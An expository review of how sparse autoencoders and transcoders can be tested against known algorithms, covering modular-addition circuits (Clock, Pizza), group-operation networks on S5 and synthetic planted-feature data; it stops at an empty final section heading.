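# Testing sparse dictionaries on solved tasks: modular arithmetic, group operations and synthetic compositional data

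## What should a sparse dictionary recover, and why test it on a solved task?

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, a few of which add together to approximate the internal state of a neural network on a given input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, use these dictionaries to divide a network's internal activity into parts small enough to understand one at a time. They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that became popular in 2023 for studying the internals of language models.

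An SAE always returns some set of parts, but it is harder to tell whether the network computes with those parts. For a large language model, there is no independent list to check them against, but there is one for a few small tasks. Researchers have worked out the algorithm small networks learn for modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third), including the intermediate quantities the networks compute. They can also build artificial data from features they choose. In both cases, researchers know the features or algorithm independently of the dictionary, so they can compare them with what the dictionary has learned.

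### Activations, directions and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. A layer with 512 neurons turns every input into a point, or vector, in a space of 512 dimensions.

Reading such a vector neuron by neuron often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells an observer very little.

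The alternative is to look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature of the input has its own direction. The layer's activation vector is then a weighted sum of these directions. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$.

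A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. The interference rarely matters if features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network also stored the others, at angles that were no longer perpendicular.

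So recovering the features requires finding more directions than there are neurons and relying on sparsity to identify the few that are active. One difficulty is that Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" and did not commit to any of them.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a longer list of numbers $f$ that are mostly zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

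$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ computes one score per latent (a latent is one unit of the dictionary), and the function ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant vector $b_d$ plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation $f_i$. Training adjusts the matrices and the two bias vectors to make this loss small:

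$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty uses L1, the sum of the latents' absolute activations. L0 is the number of active latents. For the code (0, 3, 0, 1), L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. Researchers usually want a low L0, but they penalize L1 instead because L0 changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

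With this substitution, the SAE could lower L1 by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, which would change nothing else. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing the length of the directions. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

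Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown feature directions $g_j$, and they want a dictionary in which every $g_j$ has some latent pointing nearly the same way. The training loss depends on reconstruction error and sparsity, not on the $g_j$, so the features can be recovered only as a by-product. Cunningham and colleagues cite both experiments and theory in which this happens.

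There are also reasons to doubt that an SAE must find the true features. A commenter on Demian Till's LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* considers an SAE with unlimited latents and data. It could give every possible input its own latent, achieving perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. Another commenter doubts that a single encoder layer could keep the neighbouring latents inactive. Even so, a perfect score on the loss doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary.

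A transcoder has the same architecture and differs from an SAE in its target. It reads the input of a layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs on the MLP sublayers of language models (the blocks of ordinary neurons inside a transformer), with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

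where $z(x)$ is the transcoder's sparse code and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ its output. Their motive was to describe what a layer does in general. Suppose an SAE latent for Polish surnames sits before the MLP, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps to switch on some latent after the MLP. Would English surnames do the same? Are there sentences where the Polish latent fires and the later one stays off? One sentence cannot settle that. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is the earlier latent's activation times a number that depends only on the weights, and that number holds for every input.

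### Shapes and colours

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares two ways a network could encode coloured shapes, an example borrowed from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Each shape is a circle, triangle or square, in white, red, green, blue or black. One scheme has a unit for every pair, such as "red square", which takes 15 units. The other has a unit for each colour and each shape, which takes 8, and represents a red square by switching on "red" and "square" together.

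The same choice applies to sparse dictionaries. A compositional dictionary has latents for the separate factors and combines them to describe any mixture. A compound feature is a latent that stands for one particular combination, or even one particular input, where separate reusable latents would do. The compound dictionary is sparser, with one active latent per object instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favors it. The compositional dictionary is smaller, and the difference grows as factors are added. If the objects also come in four sizes, it needs 12 latents, while the compound dictionary needs 60.

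(*Compositional* has a neighbouring sense. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) asks whether the effects of single latents on a model's behaviour add up when several act together. A linear decoder does not guarantee this, since later layers can make the effects reinforce or suppress one another.)

Compound features are hard to catch because each one can be faultless. Suppose the network builds its activation for a red square by adding a colour vector and a shape vector, $c_{red} + s_{square}$, and likewise for the other 14 objects. A dictionary with 15 compound latents reconstructs all of them perfectly. Its red-square latent fires on every red square and on nothing else, and an inspector who checks the other 14 finds no error there either. But the rule that generated the activations, one colour vector plus one shape vector, is missing from all 15 descriptions.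 It exists only as a relation among them:

$$v_{red,\,square} - v_{red,\,circle} = v_{blue,\,square} - v_{blue,\,circle}$$

where $v$ is the activation vector for an object. Somebody who already suspected the rule could find it by comparing directions. Somebody reading the latents one at a time could not. Till makes the practical version of this point in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*: a latent for a combination can still get a sensible-looking interpretation, and it is unclear how to tell it from a latent for a single feature.

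Without the rule, the compound dictionary has no latent for red triangles if the training data contain none, whereas the compositional dictionary can represent them with its "red" and "triangle" latents. And if a later layer responds to red things of any shape, the compound dictionary shows three separate connections where the network has one.

A compound feature can be correct, because a network might really encode pairs. Olah notes that pair units allow a later neuron to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles and white circles, which a linear readout of separate color and shape units cannot do. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) does not reveal which scheme a network uses, because it would find "red" even in a network made of pair units, which has no red feature.

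*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, turns this into a general complaint. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistics of a layer compactly, from features of the model, which the later layers use. Given blue and red squares and circles, an SAE with four latents will learn the four colour-shape pairs because they are sparser, whether or not the model uses colour and shape separately. A commenter objects that this hardly matters, because adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the effect of "red". The post's defenders reply that raw neurons also contain everything if one is willing to recombine them, and that the dictionary was supposed to do the recombining. The reply seems right about mechanism, but the objection keeps much of its force for someone who only wants to know which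 concepts are present.

### Two sources of answer keys

Nobody can look up whether a language model has a feature for "red" or for "red square". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out a circular problem. Researchers train SAEs because they do not know the true features, but they need those features to evaluate the SAEs. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality but found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on manual inspection, reconstruction error, counts of how often latents fire, and toy models with known features.

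Later work standardised the substitute measures into benchmarks, but two of the standard scores failed an audit by Chanin (2026) in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. There may not even be a unique list of features to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not produce one, contrary to earlier hopes.

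One solution is to plant the features. The experimenter picks a set of directions, decides at random which are active on each sample and how strongly, and adds them up. The SAE receives only the sums, but the experimenter knows every direction and when it was active. In one of the simplest versions, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) plants 10, 50 or 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space, each active with probability 0.2. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time and with correlations and parent–child relations among them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat success on such data as a minimum requirement, because an SAE that fails on data made of sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model, where that description may be only roughly true.

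Synthetic data may not distinguish the planted features from combinations of them. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, another LessWrong post, planted two pairs of features and in one version gave every sample one feature from each pair, at equal strength. Commenters pointed out that such data give no reason to prefer the four planted features over their four combinations. The post's author agreed that the real features of that dataset were not the intended ones. The coloured shapes have the same problem. If colour and shape always occur together at equal strength, the activations are identical to those produced by planting 15 colour-shape pairs, so it is unfair to mark the SAE down for finding pairs. The choice of which features count as correct needs further justification, either from the data (colours that sometimes appear without shapes, for example) or from what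 a network does with the activations afterwards.

A reverse-engineered algorithm can serve as the reference for testing a sparse dictionary. The experimenter trains a network on a task without specifying the solution, then uses weights and interventions to work out what the network computes. In modular addition, the solution involves sines and cosines of the input numbers. These are variables of the algorithm, which the network computes once and reuses across inputs, so they are features of the model in Apollo's sense and not just a convenient description of a layer. However, the reverse-engineered algorithm is itself a research finding and can be incomplete.

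Researchers have a similar but partial answer key for a real language model, covering one type of sentence. Earlier work traced how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Makelov and colleagues used the variables in that account (the two names and their order) to build a labelled dictionary, and compared SAEs with it. The SAEs learned interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model's answer than the labelled dictionary did. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison could undervalue a dictionary that divides the task in ways no human would choose.

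### Three grades of success

"The dictionary recovered the variables" can mean at least three things, and a dictionary may manage one and fail the next.

The weakest requirement is that the dictionary's directions together span the part of activation space in which the variables make a difference. The 15 compound latents pass this test, since "red square" minus "blue square" gives the difference between red and blue, and other subtractions give the rest. The raw neurons also pass trivially, so passing shows only that the information was preserved.

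A stricter standard is that individual latents match individual variables. The common score for this is the mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). With true directions $g_1, \dots, g_N$ and learned directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$,

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i}\; \frac{d_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is each true feature's highest cosine with any direction in the dictionary, averaged over the true features. A perfect dictionary scores 1 regardless of the order of its latents.

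A dictionary can have an intermediate MMCS without containing any correct latents. If the eight colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally long, a "red square" latent is at 45 degrees to both red and square, so its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$. A dictionary of 15 such compound latents therefore has an MMCS of about 0.71. The score also doesn't penalise extra latents, so a dictionary with eight correct latents and a thousand useless ones still scores 1.

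Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a variant of MMCS that pairs latents and features one to one, so no latent can be the best match for two features. (The coloured shapes would still score 0.71, because 15 latents are enough to give each feature a different one.) They also check whether each latent fires when its feature is present, since a latent can have the right direction but fire at the wrong times. For language models, we have no $g_j$ to put into the formula, and *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that researchers commonly use a larger learned dictionary instead. This measures agreement between dictionaries, and two dictionaries can agree on the same compound features.

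The most demanding standard, especially relevant to transcoders, is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the dictionary to compute the output by the same mechanism as the network. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the move from SAEs to transcoders was a bigger change than people noticed then, because transcoders model a computation rather than a representation. An SAE with an inconvenient set of directions still validly describes what the activations contain. A transcoder can have clean latents and small errors on its training data while using a different mechanism from the network's, much as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. It may then fail on inputs where the two mechanisms produce different outputs.

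Testing whether a dictionary reproduces a network's mechanism requires knowing the network's computation as well as the true feature directions. Synthetic data with planted features are enough to test the span and the individual latents, but no network has processed these data, so they contain no mechanism to reproduce.

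## Which algorithms are known well enough to serve as an answer key?

Modular addition comes closest to a fully solved task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to add two numbers modulo 113, and worked out from its weights and activations how it adds them. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It memorised these first and began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern that researchers call grokking.

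The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP with 512 neurons. The attention layer brings information about both numbers to the same position. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

### Adding on a clock face

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Each hour turns the hour hand 30 degrees, so adding hours means adding angles and ignoring full turns. The network adds numbers the same way, using several clock faces at once, each with 113 positions. On the face with frequency $k$, adding 1 turns the hand by the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has four steps.

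1. The embedding, a learned table with one vector per input number, supplies $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$. These are the coordinates of the two hands.
2. Attention and the MLP combine them into the coordinates of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) + \cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

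3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights turn the hand back by $w_k c$. This step is linear, because the cosine and sine of $w_k c$ are constants stored in the weights:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds the results for its key frequencies, so the logit for $c$ is roughly $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ with positive weights $\alpha_k$.

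At the right answer the angle is zero and every cosine equals 1. A single frequency would rank the right answer first, but by a small margin. This network's key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one position short of a full turn. With the cosines at all five frequencies weighted equally and added, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

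A sparse dictionary for this network therefore has a definite target of 20 variables for the inputs (a sine and a cosine of each number at each key frequency) and 10 for the sum. The algorithm determines the plane that each sine and cosine pair spans, but not the axes within it, because rotating the pair by a fixed angle changes both coordinates without changing the algorithm. So a fair test has to accept any pair of axes that spans the same plane.

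### The ablation evidence

Nanda and colleagues found that they could approximate the matrix that turns MLP activations into logits using ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's norm. They then measured the MLP's activity along each direction for every pair of inputs, and $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

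A good fit could still miss something the network depends on. Ablations test for this by deleting part of the network's activity and measuring the change in loss (the network's prediction error). Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, while deleting those ten made the network worse than uniform guessing. In the logits, removing any one key frequency raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies together lowered it by 70%. If the network also relied on some mechanism outside the account, deleting everything outside the account should have raised the loss.

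The account is weaker inside the MLP. A formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and the other 79 fit less well. The formulas also describe what the neurons output without explaining how neurons that add their inputs and cut off negative values produce products of cosines.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and showed that a slightly different network adds in another way. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the Clock. The other also learned to add, although its attention was held constant and could only average the two embeddings. The Clock multiplies a cosine of $a$ by a cosine of $b$, and attention can help with that only if it responds to the inputs.

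Its inputs still lie on circles. Picture the two numbers as points on the rim of a clock face. The point halfway between them lies inside the face, at

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network has to find the line, as if the face were a pizza and each answer had two opposite slices. The difference $a-b$ affects only how far out the midpoint lies and on which side of the centre. The MLP removes the side with an operation like an absolute value and doubles the angle, and the readout then works as in the Clock. The resulting logit is

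$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes some pairs hard. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several faces helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one face is usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy was 32.8%. When they kept three, it was 91.4%.

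They had two other reasons to think the networks differed. For a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. If a network uses only the average of the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, the same small change to either embedding should have the same effect on a logit. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

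An SAE trained on the embeddings could not distinguish Clock from Pizza, since both place the inputs on circles. After the MLP, their variables also match, apart from the extra factor. The algorithms differ in how they compute the second set of variables from the first, which matters most for a transcoder. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between Clock and Pizza as they varied the network's width and the strength of attention. They also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and networks whose embeddings formed lines or looping curves instead of circles.

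### The MLP as a numerical integral

Zhong and colleagues knew that the MLP doubles the angle because they had run it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They used the same task and constant attention, with $p = 59$ and 512 neurons, and found that each neuron works mostly at a single key frequency $w$. Each neuron has an input phase $\phi_i$, the angle at which it responds most (up to sign), and an output phase, which determines the answers it favours. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase ($R^2 > 0.99$ for one key frequency).

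Leaving aside the factor that depends on $a-b$, neuron $i$ contributes to the logit for $c$ in proportion to

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi_i)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$$

No single neuron computes the doubled angle. But the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding the neurons approximates an integral over all phases, and that integral has a simple value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

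Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle under the curve. Its phase gives the rectangle's position, the expression above gives the height, and the size of its weights gives the width. The doubling comes from the ReLU, which cuts off the negative half of a cosine wave and leaves a shape that contains a wave of twice the frequency. Output weights with doubled phases pick out that wave.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the sum of rectangles differed from the integral by 3% to 5% at the four key frequencies. They also proved an upper bound on this error that can be computed from the weights, without trying every input. The bound is 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the large gap between the bound and the true error to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. Across 151 training runs, 100 networks had matching input and output frequencies in every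 neuron counted. The measured errors were below 10% in 82% of the network–frequency pairs from those 100 networks.

One result did not fit. The network's mechanism was Pizza, but the Clock formula described its logits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. The cause is a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

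When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the main face, the Pizza factor is close to 0 and $-\cos(w(a-b))$ is close to 1, so the second frequency supports the right answer where Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles on which nearly opposite pairs lie close together, but concluded that these contributed little to the predictions. In Yip and colleagues' networks, the doubled frequencies change the shape of the output enough to make a Pizza network look like a Clock.

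He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, filled another gap, which was how neurons of different frequencies combine. Their network is simpler, with 512 hidden neurons, no attention and $p = 23$, and it uses all 11 possible frequencies. One neuron alone produces the correct wave plus two unwanted waves that depend on its phase. Evenly spread phases cancel the unwanted waves. For an idealised network whose neurons square their input, He and colleagues proved that the logit for $c$ is then proportional to

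$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b]$$

where a bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 there is a peak at 11, as there should be, and two peaks half as high at 6 and 16. They come from the squared Pizza factor $\cos^2(w(a-b)/2)$, which yields waves centred on $2a$ and $2b$ when multiplied out. The squaring is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU here. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with a square in the trained network, its accuracy stayed perfect, while a cube reduced it to about chance.

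### From clock faces to representations

Modular addition is an example of a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element that undoes it. The rule must also be associative, so that grouping the steps differently gives the same result. The 120 ways to rearrange five items form another group, called $S_5$. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can change the result.

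*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the Clock is a special case of an algorithm that uses representations and works for every finite group. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices for $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix for $ab$, or $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For modular addition, the matrix for $a$ can be the rotation by the angle $w_k a$. A representation is irreducible if there is no smaller nonzero subspace that all its matrices map into itself. Every finite group has a finite number of irreducible representations, and the general algorithm uses them in place of the Clock's frequencies.

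The network then needs a way to pick the answer. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and among the matrices of a representation it is largest for the identity matrix. So the algorithm gives candidate $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$. If $c = ab$, then $abc^{-1}$ is the identity and the score is at its maximum. For rotations the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the Clock's logit.

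Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on $S_5$. The network used two irreducible representations. The sign representation is a single number, +1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation is four-dimensional. Each rearrangement shuffles five coordinates and leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and a 4×4 matrix describes its effect on the other four dimensions.

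The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest did not affect the loss. The embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions for the entries of a four-by-four matrix and one for the sign. In the hidden layer, $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation accounted for only 11% of the variance of the relevant neurons, and most of the remainder was $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$. Yet deleting $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ did not raise the loss, while deleting $\rho(ab)$ raised it from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55. Because an SAE minimises reconstruction error, one trained on this layer would therefore gain most from representing $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, which the output doesn't use.

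### Representations or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on $S_5$ with the same architecture but found no matrix multiplication except for the sign, where it is just the multiplication of two numbers. They instead explain the network's computation with subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the rearrangements that leave item 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset, such as all the rearrangements that move item 1 to position 5.

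A single neuron can help detect that coset. Suppose the first rearrangement moves item 1 to position $j$, and the second moves whatever is in position $i$ to position 5. Together they move item 1 to position 5 exactly when $i = j$. The neuron assigns the five positions values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, adds the value for $i$, subtracts the value for $j$ and applies ReLU. The result is 0 if $i = j$ or if the difference is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the difference is negative. If either neuron is active, the combined rearrangement does not move item 1 to position 5. With neurons for all 25 pairs of item and position, the network can identify the answer by elimination.

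The weights matched this description closely. For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for one whose cosets explained the neuron's values. In their $S_5$ and $S_6$ networks, the values of over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them much less. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 $S_5$ networks. They also replaced ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each neuron a better coset detector. This lowered the loss, which they say the representation account does not predict.

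The traces that Chughtai and colleagues saw in the logits could come from a network that multiplies matrices or from one that tallies shared cosets. In the standard representation, the trace for a rearrangement is the number of items the rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. So $\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$ is the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position, minus one, and tallying shared cosets produces the same pattern. Chughtai and colleagues also extracted the matrices $\rho(ab)$ almost perfectly from the hidden layer, using a change of basis they chose for that purpose. This shows that the activations contain the matrices, but leaves open whether the network computes with their entries.

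Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. The matrices of the standard representation permute a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the paper calls a $\rho$-set. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from this set, projected onto a direction that all the neurons in the circuit share. The five values in the example above are projections of this kind. Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they belong to a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Each earlier account had described one of these two properties.

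They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, in less time than trying every input. This is stricter than checking for a good fit, because a wrong explanation cannot inflate the bound. Across 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the coset explanation always gave a bound of 0%. The $\rho$-set explanation gave a bound of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for about half. Many of the networks where it failed visibly departed from the explanation, for example by missing pairs of vectors or having a projection direction that varied between neurons.

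Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, because the translation into a program may have been too pessimistic. Their stronger objection comes from repeating the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold. The results went in the same direction, so passing those interventions is weak evidence for cosets.

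The dispute affects a sparse dictionary's score. Suppose a latent fires when the combined rearrangement moves item 1 to position 5. In the coset account, that latent is a variable of the algorithm. In the representation account, the variables are entries of a matrix, and the latent is a mixture of several of them. The $\rho$-set account comes closer to settling the dispute, but nobody has a complete answer key for about half of these networks.

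### Multiplication with the numbers reordered

An answer key can also fail because researchers looked for the variables in the wrong coordinates. Earlier studies reported that networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime spread their weights over all frequencies, instead of the few that networks use for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this result to the order in which those studies had listed the numbers.

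Every nonzero number modulo a prime $p$ is a power of some fixed number $g$. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The discrete logarithm of a number is its exponent, so the logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. Adding these logarithms gives 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5, which is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication modulo $p$ is thus addition modulo $p-1$ with the numbers in a different order.

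Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture Nanda and colleagues used to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency. With the numbers ordered by discrete logarithm, 496 neurons did, and the embedding had four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). Frequency 56 records only whether the logarithm is even or odd, because the logarithms run modulo 112. The pattern recurred for ten primes and for about 80% of random seeds at 113.

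The evidence is less complete than for addition. Nguyen shows that the spectrum is what a Clock on logarithms would produce, but reports no ablations like those Nanda and colleagues used. Even so, the earlier studies show how an answer key could mislead. Anyone comparing a dictionary's latents with sines and cosines of the ordinary numbers would have thought the dictionary had failed, even if it had found these variables.

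### One description for many networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock, Pizza and coset circuits are versions of one algorithm. They describe this algorithm in terms of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the cosets share only one number.

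A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. On the circle with frequency 14, eight steps make almost exactly a full turn, so the numbers 0, 8 and 16 are neighbours. A ReLU neuron at that frequency is active for a run of neighbouring numbers, which narrows the answer to one region of the circle. Neurons at other frequencies narrow it to different sets of numbers, and only one number belongs to all of them. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

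The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the neurons are clean sinusoids and the frequencies are chosen at random, then by their theorem, for a modulus of 113, four frequencies give the right answer at least an even chance of beating every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum logit. For a modulus of one million, twelve are enough. McCracken and colleagues observed this logarithmic growth in networks with trained embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learn every frequency, which would explain why He and colleagues found all 11 and Nanda and colleagues found five.

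This unification is useful because it means testers can expect sinusoidal features at a handful of frequencies. But Clock and Pizza are both instances of it, so it does not specify how a given MLP produces its output and cannot be the answer key for a test of mechanistic faithfulness.

### One key per network

The networks in this literature perform closely related tasks, and their answer keys differ:

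| Network | Task | Key frequencies | How it combines the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | addition mod 113 | 5 of 56 | Clock |
| Zhong and colleagues, constant attention | addition mod 59 | 3 main ones of 29 | Pizza |
| Yip and colleagues | addition mod 59 | 4 of 29 | Pizza, corrected by doubled frequencies |
| He and colleagues | addition mod 23 | 11 of 11 | similar to Pizza, with every frequency |
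| Nguyen | multiplication mod 113 | 4 of 56 | probably a Clock on discrete logarithms |

The answer key also changes when only the random seed changes. Across their 151 runs, Yip and colleagues found key frequencies spread roughly evenly over the possible values. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$ and found that they varied in which representations they used and how many. A tester therefore cannot use the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found to grade a dictionary for another network. The tester has to run the Fourier analysis and the ablations on the same network that the dictionary was trained on.

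Some parts of the answer key are also more reliable than others. For addition, every revision since 2023 has kept the planes that the sines and cosines span, so tests of whether a dictionary recovers those planes, or directions within them, are reliable. Researchers have repeatedly corrected their account of how the network gets from inputs to outputs, so a transcoder that departs from the published mechanism may have found something they missed. In the network of Yip and colleagues, for example, a latent at frequency 24 in a cluster of neurons tuned to frequency 12 would represent the correction term that keeps the network accurate on nearly opposite pairs, but it would have looked like an error under the original Pizza account.

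## Do sparse dictionaries recover the Fourier variables of modular addition?

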